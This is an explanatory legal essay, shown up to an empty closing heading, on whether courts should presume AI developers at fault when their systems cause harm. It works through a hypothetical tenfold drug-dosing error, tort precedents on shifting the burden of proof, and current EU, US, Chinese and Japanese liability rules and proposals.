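# Should the Law Presume That an AI Developer Was at Fault When Its System Causes Harm?

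## What an injured person must prove, and who could be liable

Tort law lets a person who suffers harm claim money from whoever is legally responsible for it. The person who sues, called the claimant (in the United States, the plaintiff), ordinarily carries the burden of proof, so if the evidence leaves a question open, the claimant loses on that question. This rule is hard on claimants in AI cases because the company that built the model holds most of the evidence about why it went wrong, and other businesses may stand between that company and the injured person. Some therefore propose that courts presume the company was at fault, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care, unless it proves otherwise.

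Three kinds of party can be defendants. The developer trains a model and decides how to test and release it. The deployer builds the model into a product or service and offers it to others. The user gives the system its instructions or acts on its output. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does by both developing and deploying ChatGPT.

The question is now close to the centre of AI policy in the United States. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would do more than new rules to make AI safer. But few precedents show who pays when a model does damage or how careful a developer has to be, and a model's behaviour depends partly on the business that deploys it.

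### A patient and a tenfold dose

In a hypothetical case, a small health-software firm pays for access to a developer's general-purpose language model and builds a dosing assistant on it. A clinician enters a patient's details, and the assistant recommends 50 milligrams of a drug when the right dose is 5. The clinic gives the patient 50 milligrams. The patient survives but has lasting injuries, and the medical bills and lost earnings total $1,000,000.

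The firm is the deployer and the clinic is the user. At first nobody knows why the figure was ten times too high. The model may have misplaced a decimal point, the firm's software may have given it the wrong concentration for the drug, or the clinician may have mistyped something. Whatever the cause, someone at the clinic might have caught the error.

Real disputes over medical advice from AI have already reached the courts. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that dangerous and inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. That suit involves fewer parties than the dosing case, since no separate firm or clinic stood between OpenAI and the pastor.

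### The five steps of a negligence claim

To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove all five elements: duty, breach, factual cause, legal cause and damage.

The patient must first prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care. A clinic plainly owes this duty, but developers that have never heard of the patient can and do dispute that they owe it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued, in a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

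In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), however, the best-known American ruling on the point, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida found sufficient grounds for a duty. A mother had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app. Under Florida law, a defendant usually has a duty to prevent a suicide only after taking custody or control of the person, and the mother conceded that the defendants had no physical custody or control of her son. The court relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of harm to others, and who is in a position to control that risk, must take precautions against it. The patient could make the same argument, and it would be stronger if the developer marketed its model to health firms than if its terms of use forbade medical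 dosing.

When people talk about fault, they usually mean breach. To prove it, the patient must identify something that a reasonable developer would have done differently, such as testing the model on dose calculations or acting on earlier reports of decimal errors. A wrong answer alone is not enough, because even a careful developer's model can make mistakes. What counts as reasonable is unclear. The American Law Institute is a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers whose restatements of the law carry weight in American courts. In October 2024 it approved a project, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, to derive principles for AI harm from existing tort doctrine.

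The patient must also prove factual cause, which means showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach. If the developer skipped a test of dose calculations, for example, the patient must show that the test would have exposed the fault, that the developer would then have fixed it, and that the fix would have prevented the output that led to the injury.

Legal cause, or proximate cause, limits liability to harm that is connected closely enough to the breach. Here the developer would point to the firm that built no dose limit into its software and the clinic that gave the drug without checking. A claimant also cannot blame an injury on an inadequate warning if they never read the product's warning label or already knew of the danger, as the court in *Garcia* noted.

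Damage is the easy part. The patient has the bills.

### How a product liability claim differs

Product liability is, at least on paper, strict liability, meaning that a defendant can be liable whether or not it took care. The patient must prove that the defendant supplied a product, that the product had a defect, and that the defect caused the injury. For example, a manufacturer with a well-run factory may still have to pay damages if one defective bottle explodes and injures someone.

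For software, the dispute is usually about design or warnings, and American courts use two main tests for a defective design. One is whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the family in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over the suicide of a 16-year-old, uses this kind of argument to claim that ChatGPT was defective. The other test weighs a design's risks against its benefits, and often depends on whether the maker could have used a safer design at acceptable cost. In the dosing case, an obvious candidate for a safer design would be a hard ceiling on recommended doses. This second test reintroduces much of the question of whether the maker acted reasonably, so a design claim can resemble a negligence claim.

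All of this depends on the AI system being a product, which American courts have not settled. They have traditionally refused to treat words and ideas as products, even when the object that carries them is one. The *Garcia* decision of 21 May 2025 treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design, such as missing age checks and characters with human mannerisms, but not from the ideas it expressed. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the decision is part of a wider trend in which courts apply to AI an analysis they first applied to the design of social media platforms. But the judge was deciding only whether the claims could go forward and had to take the mother's allegations as true, so the order contains no finding of fault. The case will not produce one unless it reopens. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle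 in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The filings disclosed no terms and no admission of liability, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The National Law Review reported that a San Francisco court has coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. In the Florida State University suits, OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third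 Party' Crime*.

The dosing case is hard to classify under *Garcia* because "50 milligrams" could be either an expression within the app or evidence of a defect in it. An older decision helps the patient. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers relied on it and became gravely ill. But the court distinguished aeronautical charts, which it likened to a compass and regarded as products, and suggested that software that fails to yield its intended result might be a product too. A tool built to calculate doses looks much more like a chart than like a book about mushrooms.

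### What the patient would need against each party

The patient's easiest claim is against the clinic. The clinic owed the patient a duty of care, and the main question is whether a reasonable clinician would have noticed a tenfold dose. An expert witness can answer that from the patient's chart, the order and the record of what the clinic gave, which patients can generally get. The clinic's best defense is that it reasonably relied on a tool sold for exactly this purpose. A product liability claim against the clinic would probably fail, because most American courts treat medical care as a service.

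The patient could sue the software firm in both negligence and product liability. Useful evidence includes the instructions the firm wrote for the model, the firm's test results, any complaints from other clinics, and logs of the model's inputs and outputs. The firm holds nearly all of this evidence, so the patient would have to sue and then obtain it through disclosure (called discovery in the United States), a court-ordered duty to hand over evidence to the other side. A patient who wins may still recover little money, because a small firm with little insurance can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court awards. A high valuation doesn't guarantee that a firm can pay, either. Character Technologies was valued at more than a billion dollars in March 2023 but later declared bankruptcy (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

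That leaves the developer, which may have the most money and is the hardest to prove a case against. A negligence claim depends on the training data, the weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds), the pre-release test results, and the record of known errors. The patient has none of this and may not know what to ask for.

A product claim meets a different obstacle, because the developer supplied a component and the firm sold the finished product. The mother in *Garcia* accused Google of supplying technology on which Character Technologies built its app. Under the rule the court applied, a component maker is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. The court let the claim against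 Google proceed because the mother alleged that Google was closely involved, including by providing intellectual property and specialised computing without which the app could not have existed. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a seat maker had designed car seats with the carmaker, but its participation was not substantial enough.

A developer that sells the same access to thousands of firms on standard terms seems closer to the seat maker than to Google as the mother described it. If its engineers had helped the firm tune the model for dosing, the answer could change. Otherwise the patient would have to show that the general-purpose model was itself defective, and it's unclear what counts as a defect in a system that gets most calculations right. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that courts and scholars disagree about whether to judge a system by its average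 performance, its inherent risk or the user's control over it.

Some of the missing proof may not exist anywhere. Even developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, as the UIC Law Library also notes. A system can change after its release, and by the time of trial the developer may have retired the version that the clinic used. Disclosure helps only if the developer has the evidence, so when nobody has it, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof.

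The patient can sue all three parties together. Where joint and several liability applies, the patient may collect the whole $1,000,000 from any one party the court holds liable.

### Producing evidence and persuading the court

"Burden of proof" covers two separate duties. The duty to produce evidence requires putting forward enough to make a point worth deciding. If the patient has no evidence about how the developer tested its model, an American judge can end the negligence claim before a jury hears it. Doctrines such as res ipsa loquitur, which allows an inference of carelessness from the kind of accident, sometimes make up for this missing evidence. The duty to persuade requires convincing the judge or jury, once they have heard everything, that the point is more likely true than not.

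If a presumption moves only the duty to produce evidence to the developer, the developer might answer with a sworn statement from an engineer describing its safety tests. The presumption then drops away, and the patient must still persuade the jury that the developer was careless. If the presumption also moves the duty to persuade, the developer must convince the jury that it took reasonable care, and it loses if the jury can't decide.

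This second change matters most when there is little evidence. If neither side can show much, the patient loses under the ordinary rule but wins under the reversed one. The change in the required probability is tiny, since the patient used to need a likelihood of carelessness above 50 percent and now also wins at exactly 50 percent.

Legislators would have to specify which burden the presumption shifts to the developer. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a federal civil case shifts only the duty to produce evidence unless a federal statute or another of those rules provides otherwise. If Congress wrote only that courts "shall presume" a developer's fault, developers could argue that a single credible witness was enough to rebut it.

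### Fault, defect or causation

A presumption can also apply to fault, defect or causation. If courts presume fault, the developer must show that it took reasonable care, while the patient still has to prove that the model contributed to the injury. If they presume defect, the developer must show that the model was as safe as the law requires, and having taken care is not a defense. If they presume causation, the patient must prove carelessness or a defect, and the court then assumes that it led to the harm unless the developer shows otherwise.

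Whether a presumption of fault or of causation helps the patient depends on what evidence is missing. If the patient proves that the developer skipped a standard test, but no expert can tell whether the test would have prevented the error, presuming causation could win the case. Presuming fault would add nothing, because the patient has already proved it. If instead the logs clearly show the model misplacing the decimal point, but nobody outside the company knows how it tested the model, a presumption of fault would supply the main element missing from a negligence claim.

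Public debate often uses phrases like "holding developers accountable" without distinguishing between fault, causation and defect. The central presumption in the European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022, since withdrawn, concerned causation, and the claimant usually still had to establish fault. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers, as the UIC Law Library explains. Classifying an AI system as a product makes defect the issue, but doesn't establish that the system was defective.

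### Four positions

There are four broad positions on the developer's liability. Some would presume fault whenever the patient shows that the model produced the wrong dose and that the dose caused the injury, so the developer would pay unless it proved that it took reasonable care. Others would presume fault only under certain conditions, for instance if the developer broke a safety rule or withheld evidence that a court ordered it to disclose. A third group would keep the ordinary negligence rule, which requires the patient to prove that the developer was careless. A fourth would impose strict liability, making the developer pay for the harm its model causes however careful it was.

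## Tort doctrines that already shift the burden of proof

A presumption of fault against AI developers would have precedents. For more than 150 years, courts have sometimes made defendants explain or disprove something that the claimant would ordinarily have to prove, usually because the claimant could not find out what had happened. The precedents that support a presumption of fault are those in which defendants had to answer the question of carelessness. In the others, the court shifted only the question of which careless party had caused the harm.

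### The falling barrel

Res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself") goes back to *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 decision of the English Court of Exchequer. Byrne was walking past a flour dealer's in Liverpool when a barrel of flour fell from an upper window and knocked him down. Two bystanders saw the barrel, but neither knew why it fell. The trial judge ended the case because Byrne had no evidence that anyone was careless.

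The Exchequer Court reversed that decision. Chief Baron Pollock reasoned that a barrel could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence, and thought it "preposterous" to make Byrne call witnesses from the warehouse to prove it. Byrne had to prove only that a barrel in the dealer's custody had fallen and hurt him. The dealer then had to prove any facts inconsistent with negligence.

Courts have disagreed about how much of the burden res ipsa loquitur shifts. *The Law of Falling Objects* (2007), a history of *Byrne v. Boadle*, quotes a 1929 article observing that some courts, "perhaps unguardedly", shifted the burden of proof itself to the defendant. Most American courts now treat the doctrine as a rule about circumstantial evidence. It allows the claim to go to a jury, which may infer negligence but doesn't have to.

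American courts traditionally set three conditions for applying res ipsa loquitur. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily doesn't happen unless someone is negligent, its cause must have been under the defendant's exclusive control, and the claimant must not have contributed to the accident.

### The unconscious patient

Byrne had one obvious defendant, whereas a whole medical team treated Joseph Ybarra when he had his appendix removed at a California hospital in 1939. He testified that before he lost consciousness, the anaesthetist laid him back against two hard objects near the top of his shoulders. He woke with a sharp pain by his right shoulder, and the arm later became partly paralysed and wasted. Two doctors who examined him attributed this to physical injury, not disease. Ybarra sued the doctors who had treated him, the hospital's owner and nurses. They argued that he could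 not say which of them had hurt him, or with what, and the trial judge dismissed the case.

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the California Supreme Court revived a surgical patient's lawsuit over an injured shoulder. It held that every defendant who had controlled Ybarra's body, or anything that might have injured it, bore "the burden of initial explanation". Ybarra still had to show that he was injured while unconscious in the defendants' care, and that the injury suggested someone's negligence. That was not hard, since his shoulder had been healthy and was far from the site of the operation. But he did not have to identify the careless person or the instrument that injured him.

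The court's main reason was that the defendants had access to the evidence and Ybarra did not. It also warned that if patients like him had no remedy, courts would have to impose absolute liability for injuries suffered under anaesthesia to avoid gross injustice. So it shifted the burden partly to keep the requirement of fault.

The defendants in *Ybarra v. Spangard* objected that presuming negligence against all of them was liability "en masse", and critics have repeated the point ever since. Unlike a falling barrel, which is good evidence that the dealer was careless, an injured shoulder is good evidence that somebody on the medical team was careless but weak evidence against any particular nurse. The court answered that the defendants could explain what they had done, but that works only if they know something useful. After a second trial, the California Court of Appeal upheld a judgment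 against every defendant in 1949, though some of them had very probably done nothing wrong.

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the California Supreme Court confined its holding to unusual injuries that patients suffer while unconscious and under treatment, and declined to say how much further its reasoning went. It soon approved the use of the doctrine in another case, where something exploded above the face of an anaesthetised woman during minor surgery. New Jersey's highest court went further in *Anderson v. Somberg* (1975), after the tip of a surgical instrument broke off in a patient's spine. It held that the surgeon, the hospital, the distributor and the manufacturer each had to prove that it was not liable, and that the jury had to find at least one of them liable. In *Barrett v. Emanuel Hospital* (1983), an Oregon appeals court refused to follow *Ybarra* at all.

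*Anderson* is probably the closest American analogy to the dosing case, because it put a manufacturer, an intermediary and the medical staff in the same position. But the patient in *Anderson* was unconscious, and the court was confident that at least one defendant was responsible.

### Two hunters

The California Supreme Court's *Summers v. Tice* (1948) is often cited alongside *Ybarra*, but it shifted the burden of proof on a different element. Summers was hunting quail with two other men. He had gone uphill, and they knew where he was. When a bird flew up between him and them, both fired towards him from about 75 yards away. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and nobody could tell whose gun had fired that pellet.

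On those facts, each hunter was about 50 percent likely to have fired the pellet. A claimant must show a probability above 50 percent, so Summers would have lost against both. The court therefore made each hunter prove that his shot had not caused the harm. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss, though they could divide it between themselves.

Summers had already proved that both men were negligent when they fired, so the court shifted only the burden of proving causation. It did so because "They are both wrongdoers", and because otherwise two careless men would escape liability while the one who had done nothing wrong bore the loss. The judges also remarked that defendants are ordinarily in a better position to show who caused the harm, but it's hard to see how that was true of two men firing at almost the same moment, and the same court later said that the rule did not depend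 on it.

### Two hundred drug makers

The California Supreme Court made that clarification in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic oestrogen sold to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. Sindell later developed a bladder tumour and precancerous growths, and alleged that the makers had failed to test the drug properly or warn of its dangers. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and a generation later neither Sindell nor the makers could identify which company had made the pills her mother took.

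*Summers* did not fit *Sindell*, because both possible culprits in *Summers* were defendants. Only five companies remained in the *Sindell* appeal, and the company that made the pills might not have been among them. If all 200 manufacturers were equally likely to have made the pills, each of the five had a 1 in 200 chance of being responsible.

The court held that if a claimant sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken, each maker would have to prove that it could not have supplied the pills or else pay in proportion to its share of the market. Sindell was asking for $1 million in compensation. If she won that amount, a company with 30 percent of the market would owe her $300,000, even though it probably hadn't made her mother's pills. The justification is that the errors should roughly cancel out over many cases. The company overpays Sindell and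 underpays the women who did take its pills, so the total it pays comes close to the harm it caused.

Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories shifted the burden of proof only on the question of which company had made the DES that Sindell's mother took. Sindell still had to prove at trial that the companies had been negligent or the drug defective, and that DES had caused her illness.

The vote was four to three. Justice Richardson, writing for the dissenters, objected that a company could now be liable when it was "much more likely than not" that it had played no part in the injury. He argued that the majority had done more than move a burden, because the defendants were no better able to disprove their involvement than Sindell was to prove it, so whichever side carried the burden would lose. He also objected that it was unclear what counted as a substantial share and that claimants could choose which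 companies to sue.

The first objection seems weaker than it looks, provided many similar claims arise and the market shares are accurate. The second is a warning for anyone drafting a presumption, because shifting the burden of proof can't produce evidence that neither side has.

Later California decisions limited the rule. In *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), the California Supreme Court held that 10 percent of national sales was not a substantial share. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the court held that each maker owes only its own share, so a claimant who sues companies with 90 percent of the market recovers 90 percent of the loss. New York adopted a harsher version in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), under which a company can't avoid liability by proving that it did not make the pills in question. Courts in Illinois and Iowa rejected the idea, and most courts have refused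 to extend it to products that vary by maker.

### The contaminated vaccine

The closest precedent to a presumption of developer fault comes from Germany. In November 1963 a vet vaccinated a farmer's chickens against fowl pest. A few days later the disease broke out and killed more than 4,000 of them. It also broke out at other farms that had used the same batch of vaccine. Two public institutes tested bottles from that batch and found bacteria, along with live virus that the manufacturing process should have killed.

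The farmer had no contract with the manufacturer, because the vet had bought the vaccine. To win in tort, she would ordinarily have had to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, but nobody knew exactly how the vaccine had been contaminated. An expert thought the bacteria had probably got in when workers poured the vaccine into bottles by hand, but said this could have happened even if everyone had been careful.

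In *Hühnerpest* (1968), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, ruled for a farmer whose vaccinated chickens had died. She had to prove that the vaccine was defective when it left the manufacturer and that the defect had killed her chickens. The manufacturer then had to prove that it was not at fault. The court reasoned that the producer organises and oversees manufacturing, while an outsider can't tell whether a defect came from bad management, a worker's slip, an isolated breakdown or an unforeseeable risk. If the unknown cause lay within the producer's own sphere, the producer should bear the risk of being unable to explain it. The court declined to impose strict liability, which it regarded as a matter for the legislature.

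This reversal applies to fault itself and shifts the burden of persuasion, which proved hard to meet. The manufacturer's own expert said that its methods met "normal requirements" and that it had not neglected any necessary precaution, but the judges disagreed. The expert had called hand pouring an older method that needed improving, and had recommended better sterilising equipment, which the court considered neither technically nor financially excessive. The company had followed ordinary industry practice and still failed to clear itself, so an AI developer that pointed only to the testing its competitors do could fail too.

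In 1968, Germany's Bundesgerichtshof left open whether its reversal of the burden of proof applied to small businesses. The court took up that question in *BGHZ 116, 104* (1991), after a restaurant's pudding gave a bride and several of her wedding guests salmonella. A lower court had refused to reverse the burden because anyone can understand how to make a pudding. The Bundesgerichtshof reversed it, reasoning that customers still can't see into the kitchen and that an owner can monitor a small kitchen more easily than a manager can monitor a factory. But it did not reverse the burden against the owner's wife, who had made the pudding but did not own the business.

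The judges in that decision said that a small restaurant that buys from a reliable supplier generally needs to test its ingredients only when it has a reason to. By the same reasoning, the software firm in the dosing case might clear itself by showing that it bought its model from a reputable developer and saw no sign of trouble. The developer would then be the more promising defendant.

The judges also limited a separate presumption of fault, which German courts apply when a defendant has broken a protective law. They said it applies only if the law prescribes conduct in enough detail for a breach to suggest negligence. A law that merely forbids a harmful result does not qualify. So a statute requiring developers to run particular tests could support the presumption, but a general ban on releasing unsafe models probably could not.

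### Presumptions in legislation

Legislatures have also presumed fault, generally for one kind of defendant at a time. The best-known European example is Article 82(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under this article, an organisation that handles personal data escapes liability only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for what caused the harm.

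In *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), a German lawyer told a legal database company to stop using his data for marketing, but it kept sending him leaflets. The company blamed an employee who had not followed instructions. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that this was not enough to avoid liability, because a company must make sure its staff follow its instructions correctly. The court described liability under Article 82 of the GDPR as based on fault, with the burden of proof on the company. The lawyer still had to prove that the company had infringed the GDPR, that he had suffered damage and that the infringement had caused it. Proving an infringement can take most of the effort in a claim, so the shift is narrower than Article 82(3) suggests when read alone.

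Article 82(3) of the GDPR does not mention fault, and its text could support a stricter form of liability. Conflict of Laws' *One two three fault* (2024) criticises the CJEU for introducing a subjective element that the GDPR does not mention. A legislature that wants careful developers to escape liability would do better to say so in the statute.

Under Article 1165 of China's Civil Code, courts presume fault only where another provision creates the presumption, although people sometimes cite the article as a general presumption of fault. Its first paragraph makes people liable for harm they cause through their own fault. The second makes defendants liable if courts must presume their fault "according to the provisions of law" and they can't prove otherwise. The quoted phrase is from the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020), and Wang (2021) translates it almost identically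 in *English Translation of Book of Tort Liability of Civil Code of China*.

Under Article 1199 of China's Civil Code, if a child too young to have any legal capacity is hurt at a kindergarten or school, the institution is liable unless it proves that it fulfilled its responsibilities. Article 1200 makes no such presumption for older children, who have limited capacity, so the school is liable only if it is shown to have failed in those responsibilities. The Code doesn't give a reason for the difference, but it may be that an older child is better able to say what happened. Medical claims ordinarily require proof of fault under Article 1218, but Article 1222 presumes fault if the hospital broke the rules on treatment, or hid, falsified or destroyed the patient's records.

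Article 1170 of the Code is also a version of the hunters' rule. If several people endanger someone and nobody can tell which of them did the damage, all of them are jointly and severally liable. A rule on objects that fall from buildings goes further, because most of the people it can require to pay, unlike the two hunters, have done nothing careless. According to the China Justice Observer, if an investigation can't identify who was responsible, any user of the building who may have caused the harm must help compensate the victim unless they prove that they didn't cause it.

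Article 3 of Japan's 1955 law on compensation for car accidents is the most demanding of these rules. Whoever operates a car for their own benefit must pay for deaths and injuries it causes unless they prove that they and the driver took due care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect or malfunction. The presumption is formally rebuttable, but in practice it comes close to strict liability, because even a careful driver who can't explain the accident has to pay. Japan also requires insurance, which makes the liability easier for drivers to bear and helps victims collect.

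### Would the same reasons apply to a tenfold dose?

*Summers* and *Sindell* are weak authority for presuming that a developer was careless, because they shifted the burden of proof only on who caused the harm, and the claimants still had to prove wrongdoing. *Ybarra* and the chicken case are better authority, because the judges made defendants rebut carelessness that nobody had proved. Four conditions recur in the reasons for these shifts: the harm rarely happens without carelessness, the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused it, the defendant knows much more than the claimant, and the possible culprits form a small, closed group.

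A tenfold overdose usually means that someone was careless. That inference is fairly strong against the clinic, whose clinicians are supposed to check doses. It is much weaker against the developer, because it depends on how often carelessness causes such errors, and their rarity alone doesn't establish that. Suppose that language models make 100 tenfold dosing errors in a year, among many millions of correct answers, and that reasonable testing would have prevented 30 of them. The errors are extremely rare, but 70 percent of them would have happened even if the developer had been careful. If rival models of the same age almost never made this mistake when given the same chart, however, carelessness would begin to look like the more likely explanation.

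The developer's control over the model depends on how the firm gets it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers has more control over it than a drinks company has over a bottle on a shop shelf. California courts have applied res ipsa loquitur even to bottlers when the claimant showed that nothing had changed the bottle after it left the bottler, as the California Supreme Court noted in *Ybarra*. For the dosing patient, the equivalent would be logs showing that the clinician typed the right details and that the firm's software passed on the right drug concentration. Without those logs, control is split among the developer, the firm and the clinician. If the firm had downloaded the model's weights and retrained them, the argument that the developer had control would probably fail.

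The court in *Ybarra* relied on a more personal kind of control, because each defendant had taken charge of an unconscious man. The clinic took charge of the patient in the dosing case in much the same way, but the developer did not. Even so, a patient who is awake can see no more of a model's training than Ybarra could see of his operation.

The patient's best argument is that the developer knows more, since it holds the test results and the record of known errors. But even the developer may not know why the model misplaced a decimal point, and courts could treat that ignorance in two ways. In the 1968 German case, the judges said that a business has not cleared itself while a possible cause that is within its responsibility and might point to fault remains unexplained. A developer would often fail that test, however good its safety work. In the wedding case, the source of the salmonella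 was also unknown, but the judges asked whether the owner had taken suitable precautions. That approach suits AI better if the aim is to presume fault rather than abolish the fault requirement, because a developer can produce its test records even when it can't explain a particular answer.

The patient can sue all the possible culprits together (the developer, the firm and the clinic), whereas in *Sindell* some DES makers were missing from the suit. The logs should also show which model the firm used. Market shares would be a poor substitute for that evidence anyway, since rival models, unlike DES, do not share a formula. The hunters' rule could help, but only if the patient first proves that all three parties were careless and that the harm came from one party's carelessness, and nobody can say whose. Often, though, the failures will have combined to cause the harm. If a better test would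 have prevented the error and a proper check would have caught it, the developer and the clinic both caused the injury, and the patient doesn't need the hunters' rule.

The chicken case is the closest match to the developer's situation, since it involved a specialist producer, an intermediary who bought and used the product, and a victim who had no dealings with the producer. But the burden shifted only after the farmer had proved a defect and traced her loss to it, which she could do because public laboratories had bottles from the same batch to test. The patient would need something similar, such as access to the same version of the model, so that an expert could enter the same chart many times and count how often it recommended 50 milligrams. If the developer has already retired that version, the patient may be unable to prove the defect and causation needed for a presumption of fault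 under the German rule.

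## The case for presuming that the developer was at fault

In the dosing case, the developer can look up how it tested the model, but the patient has to sue, fight for disclosure and pay an expert to review the records. Suppose this costs $300,000 and gives the patient a 40 percent chance of proving carelessness. The $1,000,000 claim is still worth bringing, because its expected value is $400,000. But if equal carelessness caused another patient $200,000 in losses, that patient would have to spend $300,000 for an expected $80,000, and few lawyers would take the case.

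The developer may also be able to prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should look for the party that can avoid a loss at the lowest cost. If a model tends to misplace decimal points and 2,000 firms build on it, each firm might spend $5,000 looking for the flaw, or $10 million in total, while the developer could perhaps find and fix it once for $200,000. This doesn't hold for every precaution. The software firm, for example, is probably better placed to set a dose ceiling, since it knows which drugs its customers prescribe.

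The developer is also partly responsible for the lack of evidence. It decides which logs to keep, how long to keep old versions of the model and what to treat as a trade secret. Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, call this "self-designed opacity" and argue that it should not shield AI systems used in critical areas of life from review. Some opacity is unavoidable because nobody can fully explain why a large model gave a particular answer, but the developer still chose to sell the model, and the patient had no say in that decision.

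These are good reasons to make the developer explain itself, but the most serious weakness in the case for a presumption is that they don't show the developer was probably careless.

### Existing proposals

Hiller and Sewell want American courts to adopt a rebuttable presumption that an AI system malfunctioned. It would apply when someone uses an advanced, opaque system to make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor would have to rebut it by explaining the decision. They apply the idea to disparate impact discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, and test it on a current employment case.

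The presumption fits discrimination claims better than it fits the dosing case. A claimant alleging disparate impact doesn't have to prove that the employer was careless, so showing a biased malfunction may prove most of the claim. The patient's negligence claim also depends on the developer having been careless, which a malfunction alone doesn't establish, because a careful developer's model can malfunction too. The developer would also argue that the clinician made the decision and the model only gave advice.

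Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, proposes presuming defect, fault and causation for small and medium-sized firms and for systems that are not high-risk. Hacker divides high-risk systems by whether society expects them to cause harm. A credit-scoring model has to turn some people down, so a refusal does not by itself show that anything went wrong. For these "legitimate-harm models", Hacker would presume a defect and causation, and let the defendant rebut both. Hacker prefers strict liability for "illegitimate-harm models", such as self-driving cars and medical systems, which are not supposed to harm anyone.

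Surprisingly, the software firm in the dosing case would probably face only presumptions, because it is small, while the developer could be strictly liable. Hacker would apply the high-risk rules to a general-purpose model when someone deploys it for a high-risk use, and dosing is very likely one. If the same model gave bad travel advice, the developer would face a presumption instead. Hacker's presumption of fault therefore matters most in cases where less is at stake.

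The European Parliament also proposed reversing the burden of proof on fault, but for operators. In a resolution of 20 October 2020, it asked the European Commission to propose a regulation and supplied a draft. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable. Operators of other systems would be liable unless they proved they were not at fault, for instance by showing they had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the available updates. They could not avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously.

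The draft defined an operator as someone who had some control over the risk of running the system and benefited from running it. The clinic fits that description. The draft also covered "backend" operators, which continuously define a system's features and provide data and essential support. A developer that hosts its own model could be one. But if the EU's Product Liability Directive covered a backend operator as a producer, that directive applied instead, and it required the claimant to prove a defect. Apart from that, the developer mainly had to cooperate and supply information so that the others could work out who was liable. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission took a different approach in 2022.

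American legislators have mostly avoided presuming fault. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* (Leake & Andersson) explains that the AI LEAD Act would permit an inference of design defect. That is weaker than a presumption because a jury can decline to draw the inference. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Their bill would hold developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is still a test of fault, and it doesn't by itself change who has to prove it.

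On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. If so, the draft would make fault irrelevant rather than presume it. A developer with excellent test records would overcome a presumption of fault but would still be liable under the CLAIM Act. The victim would still have to prove that the agent caused the loss, unless the statute separately presumed causation.

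The American proposal closest to a presumption of fault may be one that judges could adopt themselves. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that a claimant should get to a jury without further evidence of breach if the model did something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or something that clearly defied legitimate expectations of safety. A tenfold overdose arguably meets the second test. The patient would still have to persuade the jury, as with res ipsa loquitur, but the developer could no longer end the case early by pointing out that the patient had no evidence about how it tested the model.

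### What the rule would have to specify

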